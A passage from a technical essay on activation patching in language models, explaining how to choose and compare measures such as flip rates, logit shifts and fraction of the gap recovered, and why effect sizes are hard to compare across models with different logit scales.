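| Random interventions of equal size | Any change of that size has the same effect |
| Patches in both directions | It always favours one label |
| A separate plot of each answer's logit | It supports the target answer, when it only weakens the rival |
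| Label mass after the patch | It changes the choice, when it stops the model from answering |

The unrelated questions should cover a range of starting margins, and the experimenter should compare their shifts in both logits and probabilities. Probabilities show whether the printed answer is likely to change, but equal logit shifts can produce different changes in probability when the starting margins differ. A general disturbance may not produce equal logit shifts either, because one that shrinks margins moves large ones further. The best control is therefore an unrelated question with the same starting margin as the question under study.

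If no such question exists, the experimenter can estimate *a* and *λ* from the controls. Suppose that control margins of −8, −4 and +6 shift by 4.5, 2.5 and −2.5. These values fit *a* = 0.5 and *λ* = 0.5, so a question that starts at −5 should shift by 3.0. If it shifts by 5.0, the general disturbance does not account for the other 2.0. A model that always answers A may have no questions with a negative margin. The experimenter then has to find another wording or answer format that produces some.

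Random noise needs to have the same length as the change the patch makes, which is the new activation minus the one it replaces. A stricter control copies an activation from an unrelated question. In Ding and Zhang's experiment, this control produced more than half as many corrections as the intended patch.

Patching in both directions exposes a constant push, because the push raises the fraction of the gap recovered in one direction and lowers it in the other. It can miss shrinkage, depending on the two unpatched margins. If they are −4 and 4, halving the margin recovers 25% of the gap in each direction, so both patches appear to work. If a fixed preference makes them 2 and 5, halving takes the lower margin to 1 and the higher one to 2.5. The fractions recovered are then −33% and 83%, and this mismatch reveals the disturbance.

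Subtracting the mean logit over the vocabulary from each answer's logit shows whether Yes rose or No fell. A drop in No suggests damage but doesn't prove it, since a genuine signal could also suppress the wrong answer. Godet sees the margin's stability as an advantage even when the model produces nonsense, but that stability is also why the experimenter needs to check the label mass.

The most direct control compares two patches into the same run, one from a question whose answer is A and one from a question whose answer is B. Suppose the margin for A over B is 3.5 without a patch, and the A patch lowers it to 3.1 while the B patch lowers it to 1.9. Both patches weakened the preference for A, which suggests a general disturbance, but the difference of 1.2 between them depends on what the experimenter copied. If the two patches are equally large and disruptive, and the difference recurs over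 many matched pairs, neither a shift common to both patches nor a general shrinking of the margin can explain it.

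## Can results be compared between models?

When researchers patch several models, the printed answers often vary in some and hardly at all in others. If they count flips in the first group and measure logit shifts in the second, they can't compare a flip rate of 60% with a shift of 1.4 nats, because a flip rate is a share of questions and a logit shift is a distance in nats.

A flip rate and a logit shift can describe the same effect. In the four-question example, patches that moved the margin by 2.1 flipped no answers with the fixed preference, but would have flipped both without it. A paper that reported "100% flips" for a model without the preference and "a shift of 2.1" for a model with it would appear to report different effects, although the patches moved the margin by the same amount in both models.

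Counting answer flips in one model and measuring logit shifts in another also can't safely show that an effect is present in one and absent in the other, because the two measures have different thresholds. An answer flips only if the shift is larger than the margin it has to overcome. A mean logit shift counts as an effect once it clearly exceeds its standard error, which shrinks as the experimenter adds questions. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.5, an experiment with 400 questions has a standard error of 0.025 and can detect a mean shift of 0.05. A shift that small would flip only answers that started within 0.05 of a tie. A model with no flips may therefore have responded more strongly than a model with a statistically significant shift.

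### The same measure for both models

Using one measure for every model removes the mismatch in units, but the choice of measure can still decide which model comes out ahead. Suppose an experimenter patches models X and Y with the same pair of prompts and records the margin of the correct answer over the wrong one:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Margin, corrupted run | −3 | −2 |
| Margin, patched run | −1 | +1 |
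| Margin, clean run | +1 | +10 |
| Raw shift | 2 | 3 |
| Gain in the correct answer's share | 22 points | 61 points |
| Does the answer flip? | No | Yes |
| Fraction recovered, from margins | 50% | 25% |
| Fraction recovered, from shares | 32% | 69% |

Y scores higher on the raw shift, the gain in probability and the flip. X scores higher on the fraction recovered, unless the experimenter computes it from probabilities, when Y does. All of these figures are correct. The patch changed Y's answer more than X's, but it recovered a smaller fraction of the difference between Y's two unpatched runs.

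The flip is easier to interpret on the scale of the fraction recovered. A patch that raises the margin flips the answer once it recovers more than

$$R^* = \frac{-d_{\text{corrupted}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A patch must recover 75% of the gap between the unpatched runs to flip X's answer, but only 17% to flip Y's. A patch that recovered half of the gap in both models would therefore flip Y's answer and leave X's unchanged. If a fixed preference keeps the margins of both unpatched runs on the same side of zero, even recovering the whole gap would not flip the answer. A difference in flip rates between two models can therefore come entirely from their unpatched margins.

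### Where the logit scale comes from

A shift of 3 nats multiplies the odds of one answer against another by about 20 in any model. But the same shift can be large for one model and small for another, because models differ in their logit scale, the typical size of their logit differences.

Logit differences can have different scales even in an early and a late checkpoint of the same model. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the differences between answer letters kept growing during the training of Olmo 7B, an open model with published checkpoints. Post-training can widen the differences further. Lovering and colleagues measured a drop in entropy in tuned models, which is what one would expect if tuning increased the gaps between the logits.

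The size of the margin also depends on the model's architecture. A common form of the final normalisation divides the hidden state by its root mean square. Before any learned weights are applied, the state's length is then the square root of its number of coordinates, which is 32 for 1,024 coordinates and 64 for 4,096. Suppose the rows of the output matrix for the two answers differ by a vector of length 1, and the cosine of the angle between this vector and the state is 0.1. The margin is then 3.2 in the narrower model and 6.4 in the wider one. Training can compensate with shorter rows or smaller weights, but two models need not end up with the same scale.

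Some models also cap their logits. Google's Gemma 2 replaces each final logit *z* with 30 tanh(*z*/30), which keeps it between −30 and 30. Logits of 10 and 0 become 9.6 and 0, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 to 9.6. Logits of 30 and 20 become 22.8 and 17.5, so the same gap shrinks to 5.4. Because the cap compresses some differences more than others, multiplying them all by a single factor can't undo it.

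The simplest case is a model whose logits are all *k* times as large as another's, with *k* positive. The fraction recovered is the same in both models:

$$\frac{k\,d_{\text{patched}} - k\,d_{\text{corrupted}}}{k\,d_{\text{clean}} - k\,d_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The ranking of the tokens, the flips and the AUROC also stay the same, but raw shifts and probabilities change. Doubling X's logits gives margins of −6, −2 and +2 and wouldn't change the answers printed under greedy decoding. The raw shift, however, doubles from 2 to 4, while the gain in probability falls from 22 points to 12.

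The scale of a model's logits is more than a choice of units, because doubling every logit makes the model's sampled answers less varied. The scale should be divided out when measuring how much of the model's own distinction between two prompts a patch carries, but not when measuring how much the patch changes the odds of an answer.

Wiegreffe and colleagues patched three instruction-tuned models, Olmo 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and reported probabilities alongside logits. They included probabilities partly because absolute logit scales often differ between models. They also wanted to see whether an answer letter was the top-ranked token in the whole vocabulary, which is the token greedy decoding prints, and to separate changes specific to the letters from changes that affect every token.

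Probabilities serve these last two purposes well but are less useful for removing differences in scale. They put every model on a range from 0 to 1, but the size of a given patch's effect within that range still depends on the scale, as the doubled version of X shows. The main conclusions of Wiegreffe and colleagues don't depend on this, because they concern where in the model each step happens. In each model, one to three middle layers were responsible for selecting the letter, and later layers raised its probability.

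### Attempts to put models on one scale

Studies usually divide by the unpatched gap. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* for six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to say whether one number was greater than another. They say that dividing by the gap makes values comparable across prompts, which is a weaker claim than comparability across models. *A Implies B* (2024) uses a calibrated logit difference for logic puzzles in Mistral 7B and two Gemma 2 models, where values closer to 1 indicate a stronger effect.

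Dividing a patch's effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is unreliable when that gap is small, which is likely in a model whose answers barely vary. For example, if model Z always answers A, with a margin of 4.0 in the corrupted run and 4.1 in the clean run, a patch that moves the margin to 4.3 recovers 300% of the gap. If the clean margin were 3.9 instead, the same patch would recover −300%. Even dividing the average shift by the average gap is safe only if the average gap is well above its standard error.

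A large gap can also make the fraction recovered misleading. Y's clean margin of +10 is far larger than it needs to give the right answer. If further training raised that margin to +20 and left the other two unchanged, the fraction recovered would fall from 25% to 14%, although the patch would change the answer just as much as before. A low fraction can therefore result from an unnecessarily large clean margin as well as from a weak patch.

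A different reference comes from a study of steering by Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*. They gave a Qwen and a Llama model ten worked examples of a task with the answers shuffled among them, and added a vector meant to restore the correct behaviour. For comparison, they ran the same question with correct examples, and copied the final token's hidden state from that run at the chosen layer and at every later one. The results were:

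| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in margin from patching all later layers | 4.41 nats | 2.64 nats |
| Effect of steering, as a share of that gain | 54.4% | 82.4% |
| Effect of steering, multiplied back into nats | 2.40 | 2.18 |

Llama leads on the share and Qwen leads slightly in nats, so the models' ranking again depends on the scale. Shih and colleagues point out that steering can exceed the reference, so it is not an upper bound. The reference also has much the same weakness as the unpatched gap. Overwriting the last layer's state reproduces the source run's logits, as in Ding and Zhang's experiment, so for an answer scored at its first token, the reference gain is exactly the gap between the two unpatched runs.

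Normalising the outcome doesn't make the interventions equal either. Shih and colleagues' steering vector was 77 times as long as the natural difference between the two runs in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. The tasks also differed, with Qwen converting verbs to the past tense and Llama translating English into Spanish. We therefore can't conclude from the figures of 54% and 82% that steering works better in Llama.

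One could instead divide each shift by the standard deviation of the model's own unpatched margins. This removes a constant factor and doesn't require a clean run, but the result depends on which questions are in the set. In the four-question example, the margins have a standard deviation of 1.24, so a shift of 2.1 is 1.7 standard deviations. Dropping the two questions with the strongest signal reduces the standard deviation to 0.9, and the same shift becomes 2.3 standard deviations. The measure also exaggerates effects in models that hardly respond to the question. If the margins have a standard deviation of only 0.1, a general disturbance that shifts them by 0.3 counts as 3 standard deviations.

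To avoid differences in scale, the experimenter can rank each model's layers or attention heads by the size of their effect and compare the rankings. Multiplying all of a model's effects by the same positive factor, or transforming them in any other way that preserves their order, leaves its ranking unchanged. However, the ranking contains no information about the size of the effects, so a model in which no layer matters still has a highest-ranked layer, determined by chance. The experimenter also has to align models with different numbers of layers by relative depth, since layer 22 is near the end of a 28-layer model but before the middle of a 48-layer one.

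### Flips and recovery in three models

Of the published comparisons considered here, *Test, then Route* comes closest to using the same readouts throughout. Thavarasa and Sukumar tested Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B in six languages, using the same 250 items for each of the 18 model-language combinations. For every model they computed both the flip rate, with a minimum label mass of 0.30, and the fraction recovered from the logit difference. They fixed their thresholds before running the experiment.

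They tested whether a layer carries the truth of the condition ("the number is greater than 5") or the word the model is about to output. They patched from prompts that changed whether the condition was true, which outcome "dog" and "cat" each stood for, or both. When both change, the correct word stays the same as in the original prompt, so a flipped answer indicates that the layer carries the condition. A combination of model and language passed if patching from prompts with both changes flipped at least 60% of the answers and patching from prompts that changed only the word assignment flipped at most 20%.

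Seventeen of the 18 combinations passed. The exception was Qwen3-8B in Tamil, which reached 57% when 60% was required. Thavarasa and Sukumar trace this to their rule for choosing the layer, which selected the one where changing the condition flipped the most answers. In Qwen, that rate was at least 95% from layer 23 onwards, so differences of a single item determined the choice. For Tamil the rule selected layer 25, but Tamil would have passed at layer 23. They left the original verdict in their table and explained the problem beside it. A reader who saw only the verdicts might have concluded that Qwen handles conditions differently in Tamil.

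Conclusions about a model can depend heavily on the intervention. Thavarasa and Sukumar also patched all the attention heads in the layers where each model turns the condition into a word. This recovered 96% of the gap in Gemma-3-4B, 58% in Qwen3-8B and 9% in Gemma-3-12B, the largest model. When they patched only ten heads, chosen one at a time for their effect, the fraction in Gemma-3-12B rose to 58%, and 91% of the answers flipped. The other heads must have largely cancelled the effect of these ten, so the 9% alone would wrongly suggest that the heads hardly matter in that model.

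Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B both have a recovery of 58%, but this does not show that the models are alike, because the recovery comes from all the heads in one model and from a selected few in the other. A 58% recovery is also consistent with 91% of answers flipping. If the two unpatched margins are roughly equal and opposite, an answer flips when the patch recovers about 50% of the gap, so a patch that recovers slightly more than that will flip most answers, while one that recovers 45% will flip few.

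The comparison works partly because every model could do the task, with at least 92.6% accuracy in all 18 combinations. The study's accuracy requirement rules out degenerate answers, so the study leaves open the harder problem of comparing models that give them.

### A rise in a large model and a fall in a small one

*How does Chain of Thought Think?* compares Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B on GSM8K word problems. Both are base models and are probably too weak for a flip rate to be informative. Each problem appeared once after three worked examples with written reasoning and once by itself. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few learned features, supplied the features to patch from the run with examples into the run without them. The paper measured how much patching changed the log probability of the correct answer.

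Patching only two features raised the larger model's log probability by more than 3.2 in one of the settings tested, but in the smaller model the log probability fell. Both models were scored on the same measure, so the units match, and a difference in logit scale could not turn a rise into a fall. The difference in sign is therefore better evidence that the models differ than the size of either change.

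The size of a change in log probability is hard to interpret. A rise of 3.2 multiplies a probability by about 25, which could mean a change from 1% to 25% or from one in a million to one in 40,000. Log probability also depends on label mass, the total probability the model gives to the possible answers. Only the run with examples contained solved problems (three of them), so the features may have made the model more likely to produce any number, whether or not they carried information about the solution.

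The study also doesn't divide by the gap between the unpatched runs, and that gap would help explain the difference in sign. In one setting, patching in the opposite direction, from the run without worked examples into the run with them, slightly improved the small model's score, as one would expect if the examples lowered that model's probability of the right answer. A patch that faithfully transferred their effect would then lower it too, and the fraction recovered would be positive in both models. If the examples helped the small model, the patch failed to transfer the benefit. The change in log probability can't distinguish these cases.

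The patch was also at a different relative depth, at layer 2 of 6 in the small model and layer 2 of 32 in the large one, so much more of the large model's computation came after it. In the large model, randomly chosen features often worked better than the ones that differed most between the two runs. The study attributes this to information spread over many features, though a general disturbance could also contribute. The conclusion that written reasoning has a stronger causal effect in larger models is therefore based on a comparison in which model size, relative depth and possibly the sign of the unpatched gap all changed together.

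### From written reasoning into a direct answer

Mehrafarin and colleagues also used the same readout for both of their models, but theirs was based on complete answers. They took the hidden state of a single token in a written solution, copied it over the last token of a prompt that asked for only the answer, and let the model continue. They counted a patch as successful if the final number was correct. At least one patch succeeded for 99.5% of the GSM8K questions in Llama 3.1 8B and 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

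These figures are too close to the ceiling to compare the models, and they also depend on the number of attempts. Llama's solutions averaged 179 tokens, and patching at about half of the layers gave it roughly 2,900 chances per question. Qwen's longer solutions gave it about 3,500. If each of 2,900 patches had an independent 1 in 500 chance of success, at least one would succeed 99.7% of the time. The actual success rates per patch were far higher, between 18% and 35% depending on the layer, and are a better basis for comparison. They peaked at layer 17 of 32 in Llama and at the last of 28 layers in Qwen.

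Even these rates have different starting points, because Qwen was right more than twice as often as Llama in direct mode. A patch into a run that would have been correct without it counts as a success if the answer stays correct. Restricting the comparison to questions that the direct run got wrong would remove Qwen's advantage.

The patch could also take the model out of direct mode. After many patches, Llama wrote out its reasoning despite the instruction not to. It was right 62.5% of the time when it produced a full solution, but only 10.8% when it still gave just a final answer, not much more than its 8.7% without a patch. Much of the recovery therefore depends on the model starting to reason in writing. A model that easily abandons the direct format would score well on this measure even if the copied state contained little about the question. Replacing the states behind successful patches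 with random vectors of equal length still gave the correct answer in 20.7% of cases, so the content of the states matters, but part of the effect doesn't depend on it.

Mehrafarin and colleagues also computed a continuous measure, based on how far the probability of the model's original answer falls. They report it only for Llama, noting that the two models' outputs behaved similarly. It measures movement away from the original answer, whatever answer replaces it, so it could not substitute for Qwen's success rate.

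A follow-up by Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extends the method to 25 tasks. On average, 17% of the patched states led to a correct answer in Llama and 28% in Qwen, while the unpatched direct prompts averaged 46% and 52% accuracy across the tasks. These averages may weight the tasks differently, but they suggest that patching often prevented a correct answer. The 11-point difference between the models may therefore reflect how well each model tolerates a patch as much as what its hidden states contain.

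Mehrafarin and Konstas then turned the direct prompt's final hidden state towards a direction built separately for each question from its successful and failed patches. Accuracy rose from 46% to 85% in Llama and from 52% to 86% in Qwen. Llama gained 39 points and Qwen 34, but the intervention removed about 72% of Llama's errors and 71% of Qwen's. Accuracy has the same unit in every model, and the comparison still changes with the baseline. (Building the directions required knowing the correct answers, so these scores are not what the models could achieve unaided.)

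### What to decide before patching

If different measures can favour different models, an experimenter who chooses the measure after seeing the results can choose the winner, perhaps without meaning to. The problem also arises within a single model. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* selected attention heads in Qwen2.5-0.5B by two measures, a fraction recovered and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to the KL divergence. It then disabled the selected heads and counted how many of 32 word problems the model could still solve with written reasoning. With no heads disabled, the model solved 21.

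| How the experiment selected the heads | Solved, selection by divergence | Solved, selection by fraction recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Patches from the same problem's reasoning | 0 | 2 |
| Patches of random activations (control) | 4 | 9 |

The real selection differs from the control by four problems on one measure and seven on the other. With only 32 problems, this may be chance. But if one model's heads had been selected by divergence and another's by fraction recovered, a difference of this size could easily have been mistaken for a difference between the models.

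The experimenter should choose one primary measure for all the models before seeing any patched results. For patching with two answers, a reasonable choice is the fraction of the logit difference recovered, computed as the average shift divided by the average gap. The experimenter should also set a minimum gap in advance. If a model's gap is smaller than this, its result should be recorded as "not measurable" rather than zero, because a zero would wrongly imply that patching had been measured and had no effect.

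The rule for calling a model degenerate should be equally explicit. For example, a model might count as degenerate if one label has the highest logit on more than 90% of the questions in a balanced set, or if its median label mass is below 0.5. The experimenter should apply the rule to unpatched runs, preferably on questions that the patching experiment doesn't use. If a model is degenerate, the experimenter should put a warning beside its results but must not switch it to a different measure, because that would recreate the original mismatch between flips and logit shifts.

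The results for every model should then include the flip rate, the shift in the margin, the label mass and the two unpatched margins. A degenerate model's flip rate will be zero or close to it, but it still shows how often a user would see the answer change. The unpatched margins let readers compute the other measures. With −3, −1 and +1 for X and −2, +1 and +10 for Y, for example, readers can see why the measures disagree.

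The models also need the same questions, the same balance of correct answers and interventions at comparable depths. Each may need its own chat template and answer tokens. Any search for the best layer should use separate questions and be equally thorough in every model, because searching 48 layers gives more chances to find a large value than searching 28.

### Size, sign and layer

Claiming that a patch pushes towards the source answer in both models, or that its effect peaks near the middle of both, requires much weaker assumptions than comparing effect sizes. A positive scale factor can't change the sign of a shift or how the layers within a model rank by effect. The effects must still be clearly larger than the noise, and the controls must rule out a general disturbance as their cause.

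Bhardia and colleagues largely keep to claims of this kind. In the Qwen models, one or two attention heads in a middle or late layer signalled that one number was greater than the other. In Llama 3 and Gemma 2, information about the answer appeared earlier and was spread over more components. Patching the most important connection between heads gave a value of 0.14 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.25 in Qwen3-1.7B, but they infer that the connections play similar roles and don't claim that the smaller model's is stronger. Their design has a different weakness, which is that the clean prompts always had the answer Yes and the corrupted ones No, so a component that merely pushes towards Yes could look as if it carried the result of the comparison.

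Comparisons within each model can also answer some questions that seem to require a common scale. Shih and colleagues tested whether the steering vector for the right task worked better than other vectors of the same length. In Llama, it produced 82% of the reference gain, and the alternatives produced at most 9%. In Qwen, it produced 54%, and three of the alternatives produced 61% to 67%. Since each model's results share one divisor, changing the divisor would not alter the order of the vectors. The finding that only Llama responded selectively therefore doesn't depend on scale, but its cause is uncertain because the tasks and layers differed between the models.

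A claim that an effect is larger in one model than in another should hold under more than one reasonable scale. If the fraction recovered is higher in model X but the raw shift is larger in model Y, there is no general answer to which effect is stronger. The experimenter can still report both results precisely, for example by stating that the patch changed the odds more in Y and recovered a larger fraction of the distinction in X.

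Saying that an effect is present in one model and absent in another is also a claim about size, because it means that one effect is close to zero. *A Implies B* reports that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 has attention heads for the logical operators "and" and "or" that seem to be missing, or to have little effect, in the 9-billion-parameter version. But the larger model's puzzles used both operators, while the smaller model's used only "or". At least part of the difference could come from the task, because such heads would have little effect when a model never has to distinguish the two operators.

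Separate significance tests for each model can't show that an effect is present in one and absent in the other. Suppose the mean shift is 1.0 in one model and 0.5 in another, with a standard error of 0.4 in both. The larger shift is significant and the smaller one isn't, but the difference between them is 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.57, which isn't significant either. To support the claim of absence, the experimenter has to test the difference directly, in the same unit for both models, and show that the confidence interval for the supposedly absent effect excludes any value large enough to matter. For a degenerate model with a tiny unpatched gap, that interval will usually be far too wide.
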